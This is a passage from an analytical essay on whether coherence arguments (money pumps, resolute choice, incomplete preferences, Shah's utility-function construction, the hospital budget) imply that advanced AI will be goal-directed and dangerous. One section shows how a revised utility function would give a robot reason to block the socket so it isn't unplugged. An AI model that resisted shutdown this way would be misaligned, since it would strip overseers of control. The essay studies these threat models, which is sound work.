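At any one moment, though, nothing is circular about its preferences. On day 0 the formula gives a number to every dated sum, so there is a best plan, and commitment only has to carry it out. An agent that always honored its day-0 numbers would act as if it were maximizing one fixed utility function over dated sums. Here commitment does the same work as repair. (A more familiar repair would be to discount at a constant rate. If each day's delay takes off 5%, the $110 is worth 1.045 times as much as the $100 from whatever day you look, and the agent never changes its mind.)

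The impatient agent's commitment still depends somewhat arbitrarily on when it first considers the choice. If it first does so on day 25, it values the $100 at 16.67 and the $110 at 15.71, so it would commit to taking the $100 instead. But whenever it first considers the choice, it has a ranking to commit to. The agent with circular preferences doesn't have one on any day, so a defense of commitment that works for the impatient agent doesn't automatically extend to it.

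### Whether it makes sense to keep the plan

To keep A when the trader starts with A-minus, the committed agent has to refuse C at the end, though it would happily swap A for C on an ordinary day. ("Preference" here has to mean what the agent would choose if the two options came up on their own. Otherwise an agent that reliably refused C would count as preferring A, and commitment would be repair by definition.)

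The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in the 1980s and 1990s, thought on pragmatic grounds that refusing C can be perfectly rational. An agent that can carry out plans keeps A, while an agent with the same preferences that decides afresh at each offer, foreseeing that it won't stick to a plan, pays a penny for the same A. Both would rather have the penny, so resolve serves the agent better by its own standards, and a theory of rationality that counts resolve as irrational seems to require agents to do worse.

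Gustafsson thinks this argument no longer works when the agent has to carry out the plan. He accepts separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on the parts of the decision that the agent can still reach. When the trader offers C, the earlier offers are over. The agent has A, can have C, and prefers C. If A and C are described properly, the descriptions already include everything it cares about. McClennen's side can reply that following the plan is better than what would have happened without one, which is that the agent would have ended up with A-minus. But the agent is now choosing between A and C.

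McClennen compares ways of going through the whole sequence, while Gustafsson compares options at one point in it. Neither comparison contains a mistake that the other side could expose, which is presumably why the dispute has lasted.

Gustafsson also considers other possible meanings of "being resolute". One is that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants C. But if an agent has to acquire new preferences to be safe, he says, this counts against the old ones, and the money-pump argument has succeeded. Another is that adopting a plan removes the agent's ability to depart from it. In that case the agent had an additional option at the start that the trader's original offers didn't include, just as Odysseus could choose whether to be tied up before sailing past the Sirens. Such an option isn't always worth taking. If locking itself in costs two cents and paying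 the trader off costs one, the agent will pay the trader.

The agent may instead care about keeping plans, or about not having been a money pump. Then getting A-minus after a chance to keep A is a different outcome for it from getting A-minus without that chance, and its preferences over these more detailed outcomes may contain no cycle. (Some writers describe this as a second-order wish to be steadfast, but Gustafsson replies that a wish strong enough to change what the agent chooses belongs among its ordinary preferences.) He regards such concerns as irrational, since the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He allows that the past can matter in other cases. A mother with one treat and two children may be indifferent between them and want to toss a coin. If it lands heads for Abigail, she is right to give Abigail the treat, on his account because doing so is now fair and fairness is part of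 the outcome. An agent that cares about having once been able to keep A has no comparable justification.

If we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, any sequence of choices satisfies the axioms under some description. This is close to the objection that almost any behavior counts as coherent. Gustafsson needs his restriction so that the axioms rule something out.

Gustafsson's argument may well be right about rationality and still do little to help us predict how machines will behave. A programmer can write software to store a plan and carry it out, whether or not a philosopher would endorse each step. Gustafsson also needs only one possible situation in which a set of preferences leads to a loss, because he assumes that this makes the preferences irrational in every situation. A forecast has to be based on situations that occur often enough for someone to respond to them.

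The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed that agents with circular preferences could regulate themselves. Such an agent avoids, where it can, any choice that might lead by acceptable steps to a result it would not have picked from the full set of options. In the reversed pump, it would refuse A-minus and escape. Ahmed argued that even if backward reasoning shows this agent to be irrational, it still isn't exploited. Gustafsson answers that this is beside the point, since he wants to know whether circular preferences are irrational. Ahmed's point is the relevant one for predicting how AI will behave. Self-regulation doesn't fully protect an agent, however, because Gustafsson also constructs a more elaborate pump that makes self-regulating agents pay.

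### Preferences with gaps

An agent with cyclic preferences must pass up options it prefers in order to keep its commitments. Elliott Thornley's argument in *There are no coherence theorems* concerns agents that can keep their commitments without doing this, because their preferences are incomplete rather than cyclic.

An agent's preferences are incomplete if there are two options between which it neither has a preference nor is indifferent. Thornley calls this attitude a preferential gap. You can distinguish it from indifference by slightly improving one option. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer that pot. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably doesn't make you prefer the egg. An agent with a preferential gap may pick arbitrarily when it has to choose, but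 that doesn't make it indifferent. No utility function can represent the gap, because it would have to give the album the same number as the egg and also the same number as the egg with a dollar.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead to losses. Suppose the agent holds the egg, and a trader offers the album for it, then offers the egg minus a dollar for the album. The agent might arbitrarily accept each trade, but its preferences don't favor accepting either. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss, under which the agent never settles for an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar. It keeps the album, and since it doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album, it hasn't given up anything it wanted more.

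Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy excludes B because B is worse than A. The agent must then take C, which goes against its preferences only if it prefers B to C. But in that case C is also worse than A, by transitivity, and an agent that knew which trades were coming would never have passed up A for a choice between two worse options.

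Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for agents with preference gaps. The agent holds A and has a gap between A and B that a penny or two doesn't close. The trader offers it A less a penny, A less two pennies, B, and B less a penny, in that order, and trading ends once the agent accepts an offer. An agent that reasons backward can't rule out that it would accept B less a penny at the end, so it would accept B when offered. It then can't rule out that it would accept A less two pennies rather than wait for B, so it pays one penny at the start to avoid losing two. Under Thornley's policy, the agent has no reason to pay, because it won't accept B less a penny after refusing B, or A less two pennies after refusing A less a penny.

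Gustafsson anticipated this sort of reply. He agrees that a requirement to stick to plans unless you prefer to depart from them would block his argument, but he denies that there is such a requirement. When only A and the poorer B remain, the agent doesn't prefer A, so taking the poorer B may not be irrational. Thornley can accept this, because he needs only that capable agents could adopt the policy and would have some reason to. They do have a reason, since the policy saves them money and has no downside for them.

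If Thornley is right, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity are also weakened, because they assume completeness. His argument against cyclic preferences doesn't. Thornley also reviews the theorems that writers on AI risk have cited and finds that most don't concern dominated strategies. Wald's complete class theorem, which Wentworth had cited in defense of Yudkowsky, does concern them. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

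### The case for filling the gaps

The most developed reply comes from Wentworth, who had once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can be unexploitable. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author retract this and argue that such an agent would better satisfy its existing preferences if it filled the gaps in them.

They treat the agent as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can get stuck with mushroom if it is never offered a direct swap for pepperoni.

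Suppose that on one evening in five John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other four they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, they eat mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80%. If they gave up both vetoes, they would eat anchovy 20% of the time and pepperoni 80%, which would be better for John but would lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. So they sign a contract with a lottery, under which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter. They then expect to eat anchovy 80% of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%. This raises David's average from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

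After the lottery, the committee has a definite policy for each trade. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that agents with gaps of this kind will tend to fill them by contract, precommitment or self-modification, and so become utility maximizers. On this view, a sensible agent would commit to repairing its preferences, so commitment isn't an alternative to repair.

Thornley answered in the comments that the result depends on how the committee trades. A committee that accepts only immediate improvements misses chances to do better, so he proposed another way of choosing, the Caprice Rule. An agent with gaps can be modeled as having several utility functions. It prefers one option to another only when at least one function ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Under the Caprice Rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it prefers, and chooses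 arbitrarily among the rest. If the committee can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it makes at least the first trade, even without a contract, because John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. It may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since it has no preference between those two.

Thornley argues that if the agent knows which trades are coming, the Caprice Rule already keeps it from following a dominated strategy. If it doesn't know, it may miss the pepperoni, but it won't notice the loss and so has no reason to change. He accepts that a far-sighted outsider, such as a designer, could profit by filling the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. But this doesn't show that agents with gaps will see for themselves that they have to become coherent.

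Wentworth replied that real agents are usually in between. When John and David consider swapping mushroom for anchovy, they can think hard about the future and still not know whether anyone will offer pepperoni. He suspected that the Caprice Rule works mainly because small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance that someone will offer pepperoni, swapping mushroom for anchovy is a gamble between anchovy and perhaps pepperoni. The agent swaps if it prefers that gamble to mushroom, and if it has no preference, neither choice is dominated.

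Another commenter thought this was too easy. Keeping A can never turn out better than gambling on B or A-plus (an improved A), and it sometimes turns out worse, so the commenter asked whether the agent should always gamble. Thornley replied that the gamble sometimes gives B, which the agent can't compare with A and so doesn't regard as at least as good. An agent could try to get every possible gain from its preference gaps by always taking the option that is better or incomparable in every case, and better in some. But that rule would make its preferences circular, which is the problem that repair is supposed to fix. Under the rule, B beats a gamble between a worse B and a better A, which beats A, which beats a gamble between a worse A and a better B, which beats B.

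Thornley seems to have the stronger argument on whether gaps in an agent's preferences are stable against its own reasoning. But he concedes that an agent with gaps may have no reason to protect them. If it came to prefer the egg to the album, it would then choose the egg, and it has no present objection to that. One commenter suggested that the Caprice Rule fills in preferences only as each decision requires. Thornley agreed that this can happen, though only after the agent has met a wide enough range of choices, which may take very long or never happen. So an agent can keep incomplete preferences without being exploited, but little prevents something else from changing them.

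### Whether anyone could tell the difference

Commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* also dispute whether a committed agent behaves observably differently from a coherent one. The commenter who had pressed Thornley on gambles came to think that an agent following the Caprice Rule in effect picks a best plan at the start and then carries it out, which makes it indistinguishable from an agent with complete preferences. Given its beliefs and a single sequence of its actions, you can always find a utility function over outcomes that would have produced the same sequence.

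Thornley disagreed, and his clearest example uses the circular preferences. A committed agent in the original pump plans to trade until it has B, so it refuses when the trader then offers A-minus for B. But given a straight choice between B and A-minus, with no history and no plan, the same agent takes A-minus. No utility function fits both choices, because it would have to rank B both above and below A-minus. So the agent isn't coherent, as long as B and A-minus mean the same things in both cases.

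The commenter is right about single runs, but the point proves less than it seems to, because a run ends in one outcome and you can always write down a function that ranks that outcome highest. Even the short-sighted agent that paid a penny to get back where it started fits a function that ranks A-minus highest. The claim becomes more interesting if we also require that more money be better than less. Then no function fits the short-sighted agent, which could have had A, but some function still fits any run in which the agent keeps A or ends with B or C. A single run can therefore show that an agent avoided exploitation, but not whether it did so by keeping a commitment or changing its preferences.

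Thornley is right that an agent that changes its preferences and one that keeps commitments behave differently across several situations, which matters to anyone forecasting an agent's behavior. Somebody who saw the committed agent keep B in the pump and concluded that it ranks B above A-minus would be wrong about what it does the next day. His examples with preferential gaps are less decisive. In one, an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines an improved B. He argued that complete preferences couldn't produce this behavior. The commenter replied that an agent that likes A best could do the same, since it needn't take the shortest route, and that seems correct if the trades are free. To identify a gap, an observer would need to see the agent choose A over B on some occasions and B over A on others, and continue to do so when one of them improves slightly.

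The two views differ by an amount that depends partly on what counts as one run. If an agent started its existence by adopting a single plan for everything that could ever happen to it, its whole life would be one run with one outcome, and the commenter's utility function would exist. But nobody could use that function to predict what the agent would do next, because they could write it down only at the end of the agent's life.

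### Offers that the plan left out

Commitment protects an agent only across the choices that one plan covers, and no real agent plans for everything. Suppose that on Monday the agent with circular preferences holds A, expects a single offer of C, and plans to accept it and stop. On Tuesday the trader unexpectedly offers B, so the agent makes a new plan to accept B and stop. On Wednesday it accepts A-minus in the same way. It has carried out all three plans and still lost a penny.

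A general policy would cover more cases. The agent could adopt Thornley's policy of refusing anything it likes less than something it has already given up. On Tuesday it would turn down B, because it gave up A on Monday and prefers A to B. But Thornley's guarantee assumed transitive preferences, and the policy fails when preferences form a circle. Once the agent has given up A, B and C, each is worse than something it has given up, so it would have to refuse all three, even as gifts. An agent whose preferences have gaps but no circle is better off, because it needs only a good memory to avoid paying for what it once had. It needs foresight only to avoid missing improvements.

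*Why Not Subagents?* runs into the same limit from the other direction. If John and David learn that fewer vegetarians are around to trade sausage for their mushroom, the mushroom is worth less in trade, and a contract with fixed terms may now be a bad one. The post therefore suggests that they would probably have to commit to a policy that takes new information into account. Such a policy needs a standard for judging that information. The impatient agent can use its day-0 numbers, and the agent with gaps in its preferences can use the preferences it does have. The agent with circular preferences has to use whatever picked its plan. If that was a ranking, the agent will handle surprises much as a repaired agent would, but if it was a coin toss, the agent will have to toss again.

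## The objection that any behavior counts as coherent

Rohin Shah's 2018 essay on coherence arguments gives a method for constructing, for any policy, a utility function that the policy maximizes. The function can be written down before the agent acts, not just fitted to its behavior afterward. If the method works, a system counts as coherent however it behaves, so coherence can't show that it has goals.

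### A utility function for a twitching robot

Take a policy, and let h be any history and a any action the agent could take next. Shah's function is

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at each time step where it follows the policy and 0 at each step where it departs from it. Its total utility is the sum of these amounts.

Shah's main example is a robot that only twitches, with a random number generator driving its motor. Suppose it runs for three time steps, and at each one it either twitches (T) or keeps still (S). The generator has already produced the sequence T, S, T, which the robot will follow whatever happens. Two actions over three steps allow eight possible sequences, and the recipe scores them as follows.

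| Run | Total utility |
|---|---|
| TST | 3 |
| TSS, TTT, SST | 2 |
| TTS, STT, SSS | 1 |
| STS | 0 |

The robot's own run has the highest utility, so the robot maximizes U. If the generator had produced S, S, T instead, the recipe would have produced a different function that gave SST the highest utility. If the generator draws a fresh number at each step, no list exists in advance, but any behavior is optimal under a function that gives every run the same utility. Shah said that if the motor fails halfway through, the robot must have been maximizing a function that rewarded breaking at that exact moment.

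One commenter worried that a twitching robot could still be dangerous, since it might seize resources to keep itself twitching. Shah agreed that a very intelligent system trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But a motor wired to random numbers isn't trying to do that, and it won't defend itself.

### Departing early to collect more later

Another commenter pointed out a flaw in the recipe as it stands. The agent loses 1 now by departing from the policy, but this can be worth it if doing so gives it more time.

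Suppose someone will unplug the robot after the first step unless it spends that step blocking the socket. The twitching robot twitches, earns 1 and is unplugged. A robot that blocked the socket would earn 0 for that step, but it could then follow the policy for two more steps and earn 2. So the twitching robot doesn't maximize U, and a robot that did would protect its power supply.

The commenter solves this by changing the function so that an agent earns nothing more once it has departed from the policy. Blocking the socket now earns 0 in total, and twitching earns 1. In general, an agent that first departs at step t has earned t − 1 and will earn nothing more, whereas following the policy would have earned it at least t. Shah replied that he had been assuming a process that never ends. In that case the original function also works, because the policy already earns the maximum at every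 step.

So the recipe still works, but the two functions are not equally safe. The axioms of expected utility theory permit both, and both reward twitching on schedule, but only the first gives an agent a reason to resist being unplugged.

### What the construction proves

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Every policy maximizes the expected value of some utility function over histories.
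2. Some policies, such as the twitching robot's, are not goal-directed.
3. Therefore, a system can be coherent without being goal-directed.

The recipe proves the first premise, and hardly anyone disputes the second. The conclusion is only that nobody can infer goals from coherence alone, which leaves open whether AI systems will have goals or be dangerous. Shah wrote a year later that his essay doesn't show that arguments for AI risk are wrong, only that they rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems.

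He also gave an informal argument that something had to be missing. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it can predict everything perfectly. But an agent that faces no uncertainty has no use for the axioms about gambles, so coherence there requires little more than transitivity, meaning that if the agent picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. It would be very odd if an AI taking over the world followed from that.

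Shah suggests thinking of the representation theorem as a statement about short descriptions. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so you could describe an agent's choices by listing what it picks from each pair. If its choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. With gambles, there are infinitely many possible choices, but ten numbers still describe all of them if the axioms hold. The theorem doesn't restrict which number goes with which outcome.

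One critic accepted all this but thought Yudkowsky had instead meant that *if* a system has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah answered that readers come away believing the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky made it.

As Shah understands Yudkowsky, the stronger claim was partly meant to narrow down the possible approaches to safety. If mathematics fixes everything about a very intelligent agent except its utility function, designers can influence the agent only through that function. But this doesn't limit designers much if every behavior they might want fits some utility function.

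The familiar warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe also makes sense only for some utility functions. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight error might be assigning 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The warning makes sense for errors about broad concepts, such as what people value in their lives, but functions built on such concepts are a small and special class.

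### Describing the options more finely

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before Shah applied it to AI. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences look circular, but an observer can say that it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Described this way, the preferences aren't circular, because the same food at two different times counts as two different options, which makes six options in total.

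Dreier (1996) argues in *Rational preference* that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behavior. To show that the fruit agent has such preferences, we would have to see it take an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. But it makes these choices on three separate occasions, and we need not treat the banana it turned down on the first as the same option as the banana it took on the second. The two bananas were offered at different times and alongside different alternatives.

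The second difference is especially hard to get rid of. An observer can give a utility of 1 to "an apple when the alternative was a banana" and 0 to "an apple when the alternative was a cherry", and do the same for the other fruits. The agent then maximizes utility in every choice it makes. We can't test whether the agent really cares what the alternative was by offering it a choice between those two apples, because any real choice comes with only one set of alternatives. Dreier calls preferences of this sort impractical. He proposes asking people whether they were dividing their options so finely, and calling them inconsistent if they say no. Shah notes that Dreier thereby more or less concedes that behavior alone can't show inconsistency.

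For similar reasons, Dreier thinks it is misleading to tell anyone to maximize expected utility. An agent that breaks the axioms has no utility function to maximize, and an agent that obeys them already maximizes one.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit in the early 1990s, under which two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and mountaineering to staying home because staying would be cowardly. If it is reasonable for Maurice to mind being a coward, then staying home after refusing the mountains differs from staying home after refusing Rome, and his preferences aren't circular. The fruit agent has no similar defense, since it is hard to see why an apple should be worth less because someone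 offered it alongside a cherry.

Broome's rule lets the axioms rule out some behavior, but it requires a prior view about which preferences are reasonable, and many decision theorists want the axioms to apply to any preferences. For forecasters, Broome's rule and Gustafsson's restriction on outcomes share a further problem. They limit what a rational agent may care about, but a programmer could easily write software that ranks bananas by date.

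### Coherence in observed behavior

Ngo asks what it would mean to observe incoherence. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment between gambles with known probabilities, including gambles it will never face. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns what people will see a machine do over time, when it has incomplete information. To derive the prediction from the axioms, we have to decide what counts as an outcome.

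An agent's preferences might be over states, meaning snapshots of the world at an instant. Then the traveler who pays $150 to go around in a circle by taxi is incoherent, as Yudkowsky wanted. But this rules out some sensible goals. Suppose you want to write a book that will find a reader in every year of the next millennium. No snapshot shows whether you succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo another example, of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. The musician wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

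The outcomes might instead be whole histories. This definition accommodates the book and the song, as well as a traveler who likes going around in circles and every other observable sequence of actions.

Ngo thinks that even defining preferences over states doesn't give a usable test, for three reasons. First, a function that ranks all states as equally good makes any choice acceptable, and if we exclude functions with too much indifference, we have to decide how much is too much. Second, an observer can explain odd choices by odd beliefs. For example, the traveler may have believed at each stop that a fortune was waiting at the next. Third, nobody ever returns to quite the same state. The traveler comes home older and with memories of the trip. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later seems inconsistent, but by then they are in a different state, because they remember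 refusing. People ignore such differences, but the axioms don't require a machine to ignore them.

Piper makes a related complaint in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, that decision theorists have never agreed on a formal definition of "consistency" in rational choice. Ngo advises giving up on formal coherence as a predictor of behavior and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

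A commenter tried to defend the prediction by defining outcomes more coarsely than histories, grouping together all histories that no optimizing process, such as a programmer, a market or a training procedure, is likely to tell apart. Nobody cares whether the robot twitches in the order T, S, T or S, T, T, so these runs count as one outcome, and no utility function over outcomes can single out the list that the robot happened to follow. Losing $150 still counts as a different outcome, because somebody probably cares about the money. Ngo replied that the argument then depends on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence doesn't add much to those facts.

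He seems right that the conclusion depends mostly on the facts. Still, the commenter's version makes a falsifiable prediction that waste will tend to disappear from a system when something that shapes the system is sensitive to that waste. This is fairly close to what the Arbital article originally claimed.

### Bales on what a forecaster learns

Bales considers INFORMATIVENESS, his premise that expected utility theory helps with prediction, false "in the most extreme way possible." The theory leaves the agent's probabilities and utilities open, and an observer can choose both after seeing what the agent did.

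To make expected utility theory informative, a forecaster has to constrain both an agent's probabilities and its utilities. Constraining only the utilities isn't enough, because a man who hates getting wet can leave his umbrella at home in a downpour and still maximize expected utility if he is sure the rain is about to stop. Bales suggests assuming that a capable AI's probabilities roughly follow the evidence. He mentions two possible ways to constrain its utilities. If future systems descend from today's techniques, studying those techniques may show what their utility functions will look like. Or successful agents may generally tend to have simple utility functions.

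The commenter who found the flaw in Shah's recipe also appealed to simplicity. A policy with no pattern needs a table with an entry for every possible history, and such a table soon becomes too large to exist. If a machine receives one bit of input at each step, after 300 steps it could have received any of 2^300 sequences, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine must therefore follow a more compact rule. Shah answered that the twitching robot already follows one. Physical limits exclude nearly all conceivable policies, but not simple, harmless ones like the robot's.

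Either kind of constraint weakens the appeal of the original argument, which was supposed to yield predictions about advanced AI from almost no assumptions. Bales also wonders whether a forecaster who knew enough to constrain the utility function would still need expected utility theory. It might be enough to know roughly what goals the system has and how well it pursues them. He still recommends using the theory, alongside game theory and looser models of goals.

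### Committed agents and repaired agents

An agent that avoids exploitation by committing to a plan can commit to any plan. It might plan to twitch in the order T, S, T and ignore every trader, or to corner the fruit market. If it keeps to the first plan, it can't be money-pumped, because it never trades. Shah's recipe gives a utility function for either plan. So we can't infer anything about what an agent's plans are for from the fact that it always keeps them.

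Piper (2008) makes a similar point outside the context of AI in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. A chapter on McClennen's theory of resolute choice describes Dennis, who is trying to lose weight. At first he prefers keeping to his diet to having his jaws wired shut. Later he prefers wired jaws to breaking the diet, and at dinner he prefers breaking the diet to keeping it. We could remove the conflict by dating each preference and saying that his tastes changed. But *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* warns that reinterpreting circular choices in this way makes the claim that an agent maximizes utility vacuous.

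McClennen recommends resolve to people like Dennis because it leaves them better off, but Piper thinks it can be justified even when it doesn't. Suppose Phoebe has resolved to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital. When the time comes, hiring a limousine service would burden her less overall, and she has learned nothing new. On Piper's view, she still has a reason to drive him, because keeping her resolution preserves a unified self over time. Her choices are transitive, but they don't maximize utility "in the nonvacuous sense", which here means by any measure of burden that we fix without looking at what she does. She would count as maximizing utility if we added a bonus for keeping resolutions, but McClennen rejects such a taste for consistency as a justification for resolve, and Piper agrees that it would be ad hoc.

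Piper also holds that acting resolutely, in McClennen's sense, involves keeping one's preferences transitive. If so, a committed agent has in effect repaired its preferences, and the two ways of avoiding exploitation are more alike than they seem. Defenders of the risk argument might welcome this, because it would make committed agents more like the agents that the representation theorem describes. But it wouldn't help them much, since an agent can choose as transitively as Phoebe does without trying to maximize anything. Even if a unified self isn't worth the drive, or a machine has no self to unify, choosing transitively still differs from pursuing some independent good.

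The preferences of a repaired agent satisfy the axioms, but they can be about histories. Suppose an agent revises its preferences until they are fully consistent and ends up ranking histories only by whether it always took the action listed in a certain handbook, with those in which it did ranked above those in which it didn't. As long as it has the handbook and can follow it, it is certain to get the best kind of history, so more money or computing power wouldn't help it. Like the chess robot that plays from a handbook, it will let people switch it off unless the handbook tells it to resist. This agent is fully coherent, but we have no reason to expect it to behave as step 4 of the risk argument predicts.

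Preferences about histories also create a problem earlier in the argument. If the fruit agent wants a history in which it trades in a circle and loses three cents, then nobody has exploited it and it has nothing to repair. To say that it was exploited, we have to assume that it cares about fruit and money and not about the path it took to get them. The argument from exploitation therefore has a problem whichever way we define outcomes. If outcomes can be anything, every agent is coherent and nothing follows from its coherence. If we limit them to things like fruit and money, coherence rules out some behavior, but we have assumed from the start that the agent cares about outcomes, which is a large part of what step 3 was meant to show.

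### Holding the outcomes fixed

Defenders of coherence theorems can reply that nobody sensible counts whole histories as outcomes. One of them, in a long exchange with Shah, called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behavior maximizes expected utility. You can describe any system that way, but only by choosing a trivial notion of its outcomes and resources. Limited resources are everywhere, and even a bacterium searching for food has to use them efficiently. Applied to such a bacterium, a coherence theorem yields a definite claim. If that claim turned out to be wrong, we would learn something about the bacterium, the pressures that shaped it or the theorem.

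He added that the objection is weaker when we know what a system would do in situations that didn't arise. But this knowledge constrains the utility function only if we also hold the options fixed from one choice to the next. This is because a policy already states what the agent would do after every possible history, and Shah's recipe fits every policy.

Suppose we reset a program between trials so that it remembers nothing, and it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, like the fruit agent. If we define the outcomes as just A, B and C, ignoring the date and what else was on offer, no utility function reproduces these three choices.

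Coherence is a demanding test when the outcomes are fixed. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so an agent that always picks the same member of each pair has 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of choice. Only 3,628,800 (10!) of these patterns correspond to a ranking of the outcomes. A system that chose its pattern at random would therefore pass about one time in ten million.

Shah accepted nearly all of this. He agreed that the theorems have content once someone specifies a system's resources, and that expected utility maximization isn't vacuous for a system whose counterfactual behavior we know. He also said that knowing the coherence arguments had changed how he does things. If counterfactual behavior did establish goal-directedness in some sense, he would retitle his essay "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk" and regard it as effectively the same essay. He was objecting to an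 argument that starts only from the claim that an AI is intelligent or coherent. Someone who makes that argument about a future machine has no counterfactual choices to examine, so it differs from an argument based on a particular system's choices.

The count of rankings supports him. If one of the ten outcomes is that the machine is switched off, then 362,880 of the 3,628,800 rankings that pass the test put that outcome first and the same number put it last, so coherence doesn't favor either group.

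Another commenter suggested requiring utility functions to be about states of the world that contain no record of the agent's actions, which would block Shah's recipe. Shah first asked why an AI should have preferences about such states. He thought there were reasons to expect something like this, such as that people will want machines that get things done. In 2026 Yudkowsky gave another reason of this kind when he objected that training would eliminate the strange preferences about histories. But anyone with such a reason can argue directly from it to goal-directed behavior, and Shah saw no further need for the theorem. The bacterium may offer another such reason, since an organism that has to keep finding food in new places can't get by on a fixed list of twitches.

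## What avoiding exploitation requires across many environments

Defenders of the risk argument can accept that Shah's construction works for every policy, giving each one a utility function, and still reply that a capable system can't follow just any policy. It will face many different situations where it can gain, lose, trade or defend resources such as money. They argue that to avoid exploitation in all of them, it has to treat money consistently, which neither a twitching robot nor an agent that copies its moves from a handbook would do. The hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a useful test of this reply because he has to spend money at a consistent rate even though he doesn't care about it at all.

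### The hospital budget

The administrator, Robert, has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as he can. His options include a $1 million liver transplant that would save one child and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that would save an expected 100 people.

Suppose, with simpler numbers than Yudkowsky's, that Robert funds a vaccination program that saves a life for every $10,000 and a surgery program that saves a life for every $50,000. If he moves $50,000 from surgery to vaccination, he loses one life and saves five, so the same budget saves four more lives. His original plan was a dominated strategy by his own standard. He should keep moving money until surgery has none left or saving another life costs as much through vaccination as through surgery, which will presumably happen once the program has vaccinated everyone who is easy to reach.

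To get the general condition, write f_i(x_i) for the number of lives that program i saves when it gets x_i dollars, and f_i′(x_i) for the extra lives per extra dollar at that level of spending. Moving a small amount ε from program i to program j changes the total by about

ε × [ f_j′(x_j) − f_i′(x_i) ].

If this is positive for some pair, and program i has money to give up, Robert can save more lives on the same budget. So he has done as well as he can only if

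f_i′(x_i) = λ for every program that gets money, and f_i′(0) ≤ λ for every program that gets none,

with the same λ throughout. In words, the last dollar does equal good wherever he spends it. An observer can read 1/λ off his spending as the price he puts on a life. (If each program saves fewer extra lives as its funding grows, meeting the condition also guarantees the best result.)

For example, suppose x million dollars would save 60√x lives if spent on vaccination and 30√x if spent on surgery, and Robert has $10 million to divide between them. Additional money saves lives at a rate of 30/√x per million in vaccination and 15/√x per million in surgery. The two programs' rates are equal when vaccination gets four times as much as surgery. Giving $8 million to vaccination and $2 million to surgery would save about 212 people, compared with 201 for an even split and 190 if everything went to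 vaccination. At the best split, about $94,000 more would save one more life in either program.

The condition does not hold exactly unless Robert can spend in small amounts. Yudkowsky notes that an administrator with $4 million left may have to pass over a $5 million option that saves 15 lives and take a $4 million option that saves 8, even though the second option costs more per life.

Even so, the requirement is demanding. Suppose there are 20 programs that all cost the same and save different numbers of people. Robert could fund any of about a million (2^20) sets of programs. Only 21 of these sets can't be improved by a swap: no programs, the best one, the best two, and so on up to all 20. A rule unrelated to saving lives would almost certainly pick one of the others.

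Yudkowsky extends the argument to agents that want several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She gives four apples per orange, then accepts two and three apples per orange, so no single exchange rate explains her trades. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she had not traded. Yudkowsky adds that this is worse for her if apples have any positive value to her, and the example depends on that condition.

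### The premises of the reply

The defenders' reply generalizes from Robert to any capable system. It goes roughly like this.

- A capable system will face a wide variety of situations with chances to gain, lose, trade and defend resources.
- It will avoid dominated strategies in nearly all of them.
- Some resource, such as money, is useful throughout, and the system would rather have more of it than less, at least as a means to other things.
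- So the system exchanges the resource for those other things at consistent rates.
- Hardly any arbitrary policy does this.
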